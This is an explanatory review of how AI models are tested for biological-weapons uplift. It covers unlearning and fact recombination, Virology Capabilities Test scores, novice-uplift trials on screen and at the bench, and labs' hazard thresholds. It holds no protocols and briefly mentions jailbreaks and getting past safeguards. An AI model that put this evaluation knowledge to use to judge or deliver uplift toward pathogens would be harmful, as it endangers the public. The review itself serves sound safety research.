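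Dallas, Texas and Austin appear together in many documents, while the invented facts never did, which probably explains much of the difference. Rare hazardous facts are more like the invented ones, so a model may be unable to combine them when it has to answer immediately. But models now routinely write out their reasoning before they answer, and doing so was enough for the four models to connect facts they had learned separately. Anyone testing whether a model can combine such facts should therefore let it reason at length. A person can also ask the model for A and B and draw the conclusion unaided.

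### How well connected is dangerous knowledge?

Barez and colleagues regard recombination as one of the main reasons unlearning can't be a complete solution for safety. They argue that a serious test must check whether the model's remaining knowledge could combine to rebuild the lost capability, as well as whether the model still recites a particular text. They consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning because the target is an identifiable piece of data, whereas it is very hard to say which training examples are responsible for a capability. They also expect developers to revise the unlearning target several times as they discover new ways for a harmful capability to appear.

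Their paper argues the point without measuring how often recombination happens. The LessWrong post reaches the same conclusion but concedes that facts with few connections to other knowledge, such as private details and facts about obscure entities, may be quite removable, because nothing else implies them.

The experiments tell us little about facts that can't be deduced from others, because their designers looked for facts that can. Wang and colleagues chose the targets with the most supporting paths, and Wu, Yadav and colleagues chose family trees. A random fact from an encyclopedia often couldn't be deduced from other facts. If a model forgets a minor poet's birth year, it can perhaps narrow the date down from the poet's friends and publications, but it can't calculate it.

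Dangerous knowledge probably includes both facts that can be inferred from harmless ones and facts that can't. In the soufflé example, food chemistry implies a hot oven but not an exact temperature, so deleting the temperature would offer some protection, but deleting the advice to use a hot oven would offer none. The argument from composition is strongest for general principles and weakest for measured details and other facts that those principles don't determine. How much protection deletion offers therefore depends on which kind of knowledge an attacker lacks, and none of the experiments in this section measured that for a hazardous field.

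According to the post, the balance will probably shift as models get better at reasoning. A detail that one model cannot infer from other facts may be something its successor can derive in a few steps, so a removal that worked on the first model would need testing again on the second.

### Secret when put together

Governments faced this problem long before language models. In the United States, Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items. The compilation must reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standards for classification and that no item reveals on its own.

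If Ann's relationship to Carl were a state secret, Beth's and Carl's birth certificates could both stay public while a family tree combining them was classified. The order treats the combination as a separate unit, with its own justification for classification, and leaves the individual facts unclassified.

This works for paper because somebody has to compile the items into a document, which officials can then lock away. A language model holds millions of harmless items and can compile them on request, so there is no single document to classify. Deleting items would go further than the order does, because it would remove facts that anyone may know. The closest equivalent for a developer is to restrict who can use the model, or the part of it that covers the subject, and leave the facts in place. To decide when that is necessary, the developer would need to list the forbidden conclusions and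 test whether the model can reach them from all the information it holds.

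## Written procedures and troubleshooting: novices at a screen

To carry out laboratory work, a person needs a procedure, not just a set of facts that implies a hazardous conclusion. The easiest way to test whether a model can provide one is in writing, by describing a failed experiment and grading the diagnosis. Models now beat specialists on these tests by a wide margin, but people who use the models often do worse than the models alone.

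### What went wrong with the experiment?

The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in the sciences, describes it as 322 questions about troubleshooting complex virology protocols. According to *Biological weapons development*, a TakeOverBench page that tracks model scores, a typical question gives an experimental scenario, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test's writers chose knowledge that competent laboratory workers need but can't easily find on the web. They left out explicitly hazardous material, so VCT is a proxy, like WMDP.

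In the soufflé example, a fact quiz might ask at what temperature egg proteins set. A VCT-style question would show a soufflé that had risen on one side only and list several possible causes, and the test-taker would pick the ones that fit. Any cookery textbook gives the setting temperature, but a cook usually learns to diagnose a lopsided soufflé from a colleague or a ruined batch.

VCT therefore tests the corrections in a procedure but not the steps. TakeOverBench also lists tacit knowledge among the things it measures. But an expert had to put each question and answer into words, so the test can't cover something like how a foam feels when it is ready.

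Each question has between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the correct statements and no others. Tossing a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024. A score of 40 per cent is therefore much better than the same score on WMDP's four-option questions.

Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in early 2025, scored 43.8 per cent and did better than 94 per cent of the experts. The strict marking magnifies the difference. If every question had five statements and each was judged independently, scores of 22 and 44 per cent would mean getting about 74 and 85 per cent of the statements right.

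### Scores in late 2026

Later models score 10 to 15 points higher than o3. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from mid-2026, puts OpenAI's model at about 54 per cent, higher than any of the human experts scored. Anthropic reported 58 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, 59 for Mythos 5 and 55 for Opus 5. Differences this small mean little. On an older version of Anthropic's testing software, Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5, by 59 to 56.

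Models that anyone can download do about as well. In November 2026, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* compared 13 of them on the 107 questions without images in a revised, 279-question VCT. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 per cent, while experts scored 21.1 per cent on the same questions. No company can watch how people use these models or block the models' answers.

Beating the experts is no longer very informative about a new model, although Anthropic still counts any score at or above the expert average as notable. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined this problem across many biology tests. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is. They found that many tasks no longer provided useful information, and that recent gains were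 concentrated in the difficult tasks, which are supposed to matter more for real risks.

### Ten readers and 47 programmers

A model's score doesn't show what a beginner could do with the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Scale AI and SecureBio ran the study. The tasks were "in silico", meaning done on a computer, and involved no laboratory work.

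The researchers recruited two groups of people who reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months. Each alternated between working with and without models, so differences in ability largely cancelled out. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. They did the long tasks, typically one each, and the researchers assigned each person to work with or without models.

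Participants with access to models could choose among o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others, and could ask a research tool to search the web and write a report. The rest could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries. There were eight sets of tasks.

| Task set | What it tests | Time limit per task | Tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 1.5 hours | 60 |
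| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical problems in work with human pathogens | 1.5 hours | 40 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory techniques and troubleshooting | 1.5 hours | 40 |
| LAB-Bench | Reading papers, figures, protocols and DNA sequences | 1.5 hours | 28 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 4 hours | 18 |
| World Class Biology | Research problems in several parts | 6 hours | 20 |
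| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Coding tasks, such as programming a laboratory robot | 5 hours | 3 |
| Long-Form Virology | Planning a virology procedure in six parts | 13 hours | 1 |

Novices with models did better on seven of the eight. On VCT they scored 27.7 per cent, against 5.1 per cent for novices without. By the five-statement arithmetic above, those scores correspond to judging about 77 and 55 per cent of statements correctly, where guessing would get 50 per cent. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test the scores were 41.3 and 10.4 per cent. The novices with models were also ahead when Zhang and colleagues counted how many selections each person would have to change to reach the right answer, so the strict marking did not create the gap.

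Overall, the paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of the odds of a right answer. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose a little more than threefold, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which moved the odds from about 1:19 to about 1:5. This is a large improvement, but the average novice with a model was still wrong more than four times out of five.

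Four of the task sets had expert scores, and novices with models beat the experts on three. The novices scored 27.7 per cent to the experts' 22.2 on VCT, and 41.3 to 31.0 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Experts still did better on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, by 32.5 to 25.3. The comparison favours the novices because they had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions, while the experts had 15 to 30. The experts also had to work without models, so the study doesn't show how novices compare with experts when both have models.

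The direction of the main result is hard to doubt, but its size could easily differ for other people. Ten people did all the written work, and most written questions went to only two participants. On one coding task the scores were 77.8 and 16.7 per cent, consistent with 7 successes among 9 people and 1 among 6. Because no placebo for a language model exists, participants also knew whether they had models, which may have affected how hard they tried. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study and was added to the available models, though only 11 per cent of participants used it and Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect on the results. Some participants had tested models before, so they may have been better than most novices at using one. On the other hand, most of those doing written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers, and someone with a serious purpose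 would probably try harder.

### Models that do better alone

On most of the task sets, the best model working alone beat the novices who could use it. The model scored 49.2 per cent on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, against 25.3 per cent for the novices, and 60.5 per cent on LAB-Bench, against 42.2. On VCT, novices who could consult o3 scored 27.7 per cent, while o3 alone had scored 43.8 per cent on the full test. A participant who pasted every question into o3 and copied its replies would probably have scored well above the average participant.

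About 80 per cent of the participants with models asked for direct answers at some point. But 83 per cent also tried to verify what a model had written, and about half expressed doubt about which model to trust. A novice in virology has little to check an answer against, so checking, normally a good habit, may lead them to reject a correct one. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

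Some of the gap also comes from comparing people with the best model. Participants spread their questions over many models and could not know which was strongest in a given subject. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test they scored 41.3 per cent, almost exactly the same as the average model's 41.1.

On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, novices with models outscored the best model alone, 27.8 per cent to 21.1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps on less structured problems. The exam result is the least secure in the study, because a few participants found the questions posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data for the exam early, leaving 18 tasks with one participant each.

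For questions like these, testers should measure what the model holds, using its own score, rather than what a person can get out of it. The novices fell short mainly because of how they used the models, and people can learn to paste in a question and trust the reply. Software that submits the questions automatically would close the gap sooner. A hazard threshold based on what novices managed in 2025 could therefore be out of date within a year, even if the models stayed the same.

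That reasoning works only if the user can copy the answer without understanding it. Long projects require the user to notice when the model is wrong. In red-team exercises, where testers try to get dangerous help from a model, Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. The errors included wrong orders of magnitude and figures that turned out to be guesses. Zhang and colleagues' novices would have struggled to catch such errors. Even with access to models, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time when they reported complete confidence in an answer.

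### Writing out a whole procedure

Long-Form Virology was the only task set where models made no measurable difference. Participants scored 58.2 per cent without models and 53.4 per cent with them. Before starting, everyone had up to two hours to study the published paper that describes the method. Zhang and colleagues think this meant participants had to understand a paper they were given rather than search the literature.

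Only about 15 people did this task, and the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence. But if it holds up, much of the models' value on other tasks may have come from finding and explaining the right source. Deleting a procedure from a model, like filtering, would then do little to stop a user who already had the paper.

Reflection AI gave a harder assignment to twenty people with no scientific training and at most an undergraduate education. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for a hazardous virology project, using only a model. Ten used Beam, the company's own model, and ten used Kimi K3. An expert marked each plan against 14 weighted criteria, giving some credit for how far it got before it failed.

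Seventeen of the 20 beginners scored zero. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, and one Kimi user, who scored 56, earned most of that group's points. Both models answer more than half of VCT's text questions correctly, over twice the experts' rate. Even so, a model can be very good at explaining why a step failed and still leave most beginners unable to write out the steps.

Reflection AI's trial can't establish its conclusion that neither model materially helps novices, because it had no comparison group using only the internet. Refusals may also have held some participants back. On the BioTIER test, Beam refused 65 per cent of high-risk requests, and Kimi K3 refused no more than 36 per cent. For security purposes, the participant who scored 56 matters more than the median.

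People's own reports of how much help they received are a poor substitute for grading their plans. Anthropic had non-expert teams plan with Mythos 5. The teams reported moderate to high uplift across most stages of the work, but all their plans had critical gaps.

### From a score to a risk

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in or close to biodefence.

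VCT measures whether a model or a person can pick out the right statements about a laboratory problem. Reflection AI notes that the test does not measure whether a model would help an attacker, whether its advice would work in a laboratory, or how much better a user would perform with it. Epoch AI's *Do the Biorisk Evaluations of AI Labs Actually Measure the Risk of Developing Bioweapons?* found that even benchmarks built to capture practical laboratory skills nearly always miss many real-world complexities, which makes high scores hard to interpret.

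The same score can mean very different chances of success, depending on how many tries a beginner gets. Suppose a beginner making a soufflé meets ten separate problems, and a model diagnoses each one correctly 58 per cent of the time. If a single wrong diagnosis ends the attempt, the beginner succeeds about once in 230 attempts, since 0.58¹⁰ is about 0.004. If the beginner can try three independent diagnoses for each problem, the chance of solving all ten is about 46 per cent. Extra tries are easy for a cook because eggs are cheap, but in a laboratory each one might take weeks and use up materials that are hard to replace. The diagnoses may also not be independent, because a model that has given a wrong diagnosis once may well repeat it.

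An estimate of risk would also have to account for how many people would attempt the project, whether most of them would fail because of poor troubleshooting, and how much harm a success would do.

Zhang and colleagues sometimes draw conclusions that their tasks don't support. They report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. But VCT avoids explicitly hazardous material, so its questions are unlikely to trigger refusals. When the researchers gave Long-Form Virology, which reads much more like a hazardous project, to four models working alone, two refused most or all of the prompts.

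They also suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge that has made biological weapons hard to develop. Their results support this for expertise that fits into a written answer. None of their participants had to handle a pipette or keep cells alive, and they call the effect of models on physical laboratory work an urgent open question. The research group Active Site has tested that effect with novices in a laboratory.

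## A laboratory trial: was the missing piece a fact or a skill?

A laboratory trial counts how many physical tasks people complete, but a failed task doesn't show whether the person lacked a fact or a skill. A beginner's soufflé may stay flat because the recipe was wrong or because the folding was clumsy.

In the summer of 2025, Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind. Novices with language models completed the main sequence of tasks about as rarely as novices with only the internet. Some people concluded that the novices lacked practical know-how that text can't easily convey. In November 2026, other researchers checked the results against the trial's notebooks and found that many of the novices had been working from a bad plan.

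### Eight weeks without a teacher

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block hazardous conversations.

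Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before random assignment. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

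The five tasks were measuring liquids accurately with a pipette, keeping cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Together they model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues used low-risk materials that were unrelated from task to task, so nobody could assemble anything dangerous from them. The trial is therefore a proxy, like VCT.

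### Nine people finished

The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The table gives the success rate for each task and the rates that Hong and colleagues had assumed, based on pilot simulations, when deciding how many people to recruit.

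| Task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with models | Actual, internet only | Actual, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | – | – | 78 | 82 |
| Cell culture | 53 | 58 | 55 | 69 |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5 | 85.5 | 18 | 16 |
| Virus production | 42 | 63 | 12 | 18 |
| RNA measurement | – | – | 7 | 10 |
| All three core tasks | 18.8 | 40.4 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The result also surprised subject experts and people with strong forecasting records. They had predicted that 27 per cent of participants with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12 per cent of those without.

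With only nine completions, the comparison between the groups is weak evidence in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have had the higher completion rate, at 7.8 per cent. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, also points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

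Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. If the models had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 per cent, the chance would have been 73 per cent. So the trial is good evidence against an effect as large as its designers had assumed, but it could easily have missed a doubling of the odds.

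Limited time may also have kept the numbers down. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and succeeding at cell culture took a median of 31 days with models and 45 without. Many therefore had only a week or two left for a difficult task, and others never got to try it.

### Signs of a smaller effect

Models seem to have helped most with cell culture, where 69 per cent of people succeeded with them and 55 per cent without. If models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the gap was wider, at 80 to 63 per cent, and would arise by chance only 2.5 per cent of the time. The evidence is a little weaker than these figures suggest, because Hong and colleagues tested only for improvement and didn't adjust for the number of tasks.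 But people with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts.

To make better use of the limited data, Hong and colleagues then analysed all five tasks together, allowing for differences in difficulty and in people's ability. They estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 per cent credible interval). They put the probability that models helped at all at about 86 per cent. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people finished, which is a reason for some caution.

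Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 smaller steps, from starting a task to completing it. A larger share of the group with models than of the other group reached every step except the last one in molecular cloning. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to persist. Still, the pattern was similar in all four tasks. They estimated the probability that models helped people get further at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

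### Know-how that text leaves out

Models that beat experts on written troubleshooting helped novices little at the bench. One possible explanation is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), an essay by SecureBio scientists, distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge.

Weak tacit knowledge is judgement that experts could write down but usually haven't, or have written down somewhere hard to find. In a kitchen, it might be knowing how egg whites look just before they become too stiff. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the wrist movement that folds the whites in without flattening them. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group that works together, such as restaurant cooks who know from habit when each of them will need the oven.

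A language model can supply weak tacit knowledge if it has learned that knowledge from an obscure text or can work it out. VCT mostly tests this kind of knowledge. A model can also describe a movement, but the person still has to practise it. Communal knowledge played little part in Active Site's trial because everyone worked alone.

On this reading, the novices lacked manual skill, not knowledge, which the models had. Some of the participants' reports fit this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn sterile technique, or how to judge the health of cells by eye, better from a demonstration than from text. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without became more confident that models would have helped.

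The figures for molecular cloning seemed to fit even better. Sixty people in the group with models got as far as requesting materials. According to the original coding, 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. Most failures therefore appeared to happen at the bench, after participants had chosen the right materials.

Hong and colleagues also offered other explanations. They reported that models often gave wrong information for cloning, and that people with models requested materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones. They also thought some participants might have used the models poorly. For example, about 40 per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. But heavier users didn't do noticeably better at cell culture.

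The task results don't fit a simple shortage of manual skill either. More than half of each group managed cell culture, which depends heavily on careful handling and a trained eye, but fewer than a fifth completed cloning, which begins with a problem that people can solve entirely on a computer.

### What the notebooks showed

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looked more closely at that first part of the cloning task. Their team, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, read participants' conversations with the models and reconstructed what each person had done.

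Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, then choose a method for joining them. The original coding counted a person as correct if the right pieces were among those they requested. But many people requested several pieces and, according to their notebooks, then used the wrong ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues therefore coded each person by what they used in their last attempt.

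| Stage of the cloning task, group with models | Original coding | New coding |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right ones | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a workable method | Not coded | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Apparent success rate at the bench | 21% | 41% |

The number of people who completed the task is the same in both columns, but the explanation for the 48 failures differs. The original coding attributed 4 to a wrong choice of materials and the other 44 to work at the bench. In the new coding, 31 people had a plan that could not have worked, and only 17 failed with a workable one. The share of failures that a lack of skill or experience at the bench might explain fell from 92 to 35 per cent.

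The conversations help explain the wrong choices. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, including on this step, where the researchers had expected them to be particularly useful. They conclude that the small overall effect may be partly due to the models' mistakes, not just to a lack of practical skill that no model could overcome.

They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and that they handle badly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did. The second improvement could matter a lot to novices, who often don't know what information to give a model. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

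For the participant, the missing piece was close to a fact: which items on a list to use. But the model couldn't recall that fact, because the answer depended on the set of pieces the researchers had prepared. It had to compare the pieces and work out which would fit together, which is a skill. An unlearning method that deleted facts about cloning might leave this skill in place, and an exam that tested only recall would not detect it.

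### How much bad advice can explain

The 41 per cent figure comes from people who had a workable plan, and nobody knows how the other 31 would have done with one. The success rate among all 60 would have been 20 per cent if those 31 had all still failed at the bench, and 72 per cent if they had all succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and say only that the rate could be as high as 41 per cent.

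The true figure may well be lower, because people who worked out the right plan were probably more able or more careful than the rest. Hong and colleagues found that participants who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, so general ability seems to matter in lab work too.

But if 41 per cent did apply to everyone, about 25 of the 77 people with models (32 per cent) would have completed the cloning task once they had a good plan, compared with 18 per cent of the internet group. Better advice could therefore have turned a slight disadvantage in cloning into a substantial advantage, though not necessarily in the whole sequence, because virus production was about as hard.

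The new coding also doesn't show why each person chose wrongly. Some may have received bad advice, while others may have left out information the model needed or ignored a correct answer. The screen-based study suggests that users don't always act on a model's correct answer, so better advice from 2026 models is not yet evidence that people would complete more tasks with them.

The internet group had no models to mislead them, and 82 per cent of them also failed, so bad advice from models cannot explain why cloning was so hard either. The models' mistakes better explain why access to them gave no advantage.

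Practical skill still matters in the new count, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. But the standard was strict, requiring two finished products with no errors that mattered. In the group with models, 22 people made at least one product that was correct or nearly correct. Some of the 17 may have come close or run out of time.

### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

An earlier and much smaller trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), also found that models could mislead people about practical details. The researchers recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten used the internet, and five also used OpenAI's o1. The task was to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a common procedure that takes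 about three days.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without had finished. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein in samples from three people with the model and two without.

A difference of one person could easily be luck. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what the novices could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy for this purpose. When most people can finish with the internet alone, a model can't improve the result much.

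The observations of how people used the models were more informative. In preparatory sessions, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had none. Switching to o1, which gave written answers and could research a topic at length, seemed to solve this. But people complained that its answers were so detailed that they slowed the work down.

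The advice about the red button was a mistake about a particular machine, and manual skill would not have helped anyone find it. But someone who knew the machine would have ignored the advice, so it is hard to say how much of a novice's failure is due to the model and how much to inexperience.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future trials record which mistakes people make at each stage and put less emphasis on statistical significance. Such records proved useful in Active Site's trial, where nobody could have corrected the coding of the cloning task without the notebooks and conversations.

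### Is inexperience a barrier?

These trials are part of a wider argument over how much a lack of laboratory experience protects the public from biological weapons. Jia and colleagues think security experts rely too much on this protection. They object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier, because some of it takes days to learn and some takes years. The table gives their estimates.

| Ability | Time to learn |
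|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that the last of these is a real barrier to novices, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, which very many people have. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and thousands of students enter an international competition in engineering biology each year. Amateurs also learn in community laboratories or at home.

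Most people with those degrees had teachers and several years to learn, so the numbers are evidence that basic skills are common, but not that they are easy to learn alone. Active Site's trial is better evidence on that point. Without a teacher, the median participant could pipette to a reasonable standard in two or three days and succeeded at cell culture within four to seven weeks, which broadly matches the essay's estimates for basic skills. But very few people completed all the core tasks in eight weeks, so someone can learn individual techniques without being able to carry out a project.

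Scholars who study past weapons programmes emphasise this difference more. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which Jia and colleagues cite, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that problems with expertise and organisation held back several programmes, including some with money, equipment and trained scientists. Know-how stayed with particular people and teams, and secrecy or poor management could stop it from spreading. If this is right, a programme can have competent individuals and good documents and still fail.

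Romero-Severson and colleagues also regard skill as one of the main barriers. They think an untrained person often lacks the skill for biological work more than the knowledge, and that a trial should measure whether a model helps that person acquire the skill.

The two sides disagree about what a dangerous project requires more than about how people learn laboratory work. If basic technique is enough, the need to learn it offers little protection, because a determined person can do so in a few months. The barrier is much higher if the project requires experts to solve new problems together, and a model that gives good advice on single steps removes only part of it.

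Active Site's trial can't settle this. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. This made the work easier than a real attempt and removed most of the organisational problems that historians emphasise. But participants had only 156 hours and were not allowed to study the subject outside the sessions. Someone with a serious purpose could take longer, ask other people for help or hire someone with experience.

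### Keeping up with the models

A trial that counts completed tasks takes much longer than a benchmark. According to one of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, the trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as creating a major biology benchmark. But it took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while the participants were in the laboratory.

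The organiser suggests running such trials about every six months, separately from any model's release, and using them to check whether quicker tests are still a good guide. This would work only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a trial reveals a problem, which it can't do once a model's weights are public.

The article also warns that trials may underestimate what models make possible, because people take time to learn to use them and other companies may later build tools that make the models easier to use. It still treats the 2025 result as a reason to think the risk at that time was lower than benchmark scores alone had suggested. It also treats the result as a baseline for later trials. Before the 2025 trial, experts disagreed widely about how much novices could do with only the internet.

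Romero-Severson and colleagues propose getting more use out of each trial by finding the points where a model helped or misled people and turning them into tests for later models. Rodriguez and colleagues took a step in this direction in their work on cloning. They identified a decision on which many people had failed and found that newer models handle it better. A test of that decision would be easy to repeat with each new model, but it would measure only the advice. Finding out how many novices would follow good advice and then complete the task would still take another laboratory trial.

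## Hazard thresholds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework with hazard thresholds for deciding, before each release, whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. For biological and chemical weapons, the thresholds mostly describe how much help a model would give to a certain kind of person. They don't list facts or substances that a model must not know about.

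### Help for whom, with what, compared with when

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. If a model reached Critical in biology, OpenAI would stop development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) has one threshold for known kinds of weapon and another for new ones.

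| Threshold | Who gets the help | Task | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | "Meaningful" help that enables them to do it | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical, first route | An expert | Developing a highly dangerous new threat | Enough to enable it | Not stated |
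| OpenAI, Critical, second route | Nobody | Engineering or synthesising a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish | The model does it all, using connected tools and equipment | Not stated |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and using it | "Significant" help | Tools of 2023, in the company's 2025 tests |
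| Anthropic, new weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities | Designing and using a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 | The model replaces a specialist of a kind that numbers only in the hundreds | The best AI models of 2023 |

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached the first level for these weapons if it could help someone with few resources enough to substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties.

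Each model is usually only a little better than the last, so if developers compared every model with its predecessor, they could release a long series of small improvements without any of them crossing a threshold. A fixed baseline year prevents this, but no trial can reproduce that year's conditions. The people without models in Active Site's laboratory had the internet of 2025, not that of 2021 or 2023. ChatGPT appeared between the two companies' baseline years, so help that a chatbot could already give in early 2023 counts towards OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

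OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses laws in California and the European Union, gives examples that clarify what kind of help counts. Its middle tier for these weapons repeats the definition of High. Examples for the tier below include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and advice on common failures. In the middle tier, the model helps the user troubleshoot successfully by providing the kind of information that an expert gives in person and that a non-specialist would struggle to find.

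By this standard, a model that recites a soufflé recipe with the right oven temperature is below the limit, since any cookbook contains both. A model that successfully guides a beginner through a series of unfamiliar failures is above it. The two tiers are hard to separate in practice because both involve troubleshooting and differ mainly in how well it works.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes safeguards that were not intended to stop a model from giving out single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent, although they often do. The experts Anthropic consulted thought models would add to the danger mainly by helping with long processes over repeated interactions. The safeguards therefore focus on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences on question after question.

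### How exact should a threshold be?

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the wording of High could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices to create a weapon or enabling all of them. If ten million people had the necessary background, 0.01 per cent would still be 1,000 people. A trial the size of Active Site's could easily miss an effect on one person in 10,000, so the two readings would need very different tests.

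Anthropic avoids exact figures. It dropped tests specified in advance from its policy in 2024 because they could miss new risks or prove too strict, and because its most accurate tests changed too often. For example, a limit set at the experts' average score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) would soon have been out of date.

This flexibility makes it hard for outsiders to show that a company has misjudged its own model. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should eventually judge whether developers' arguments are adequate.

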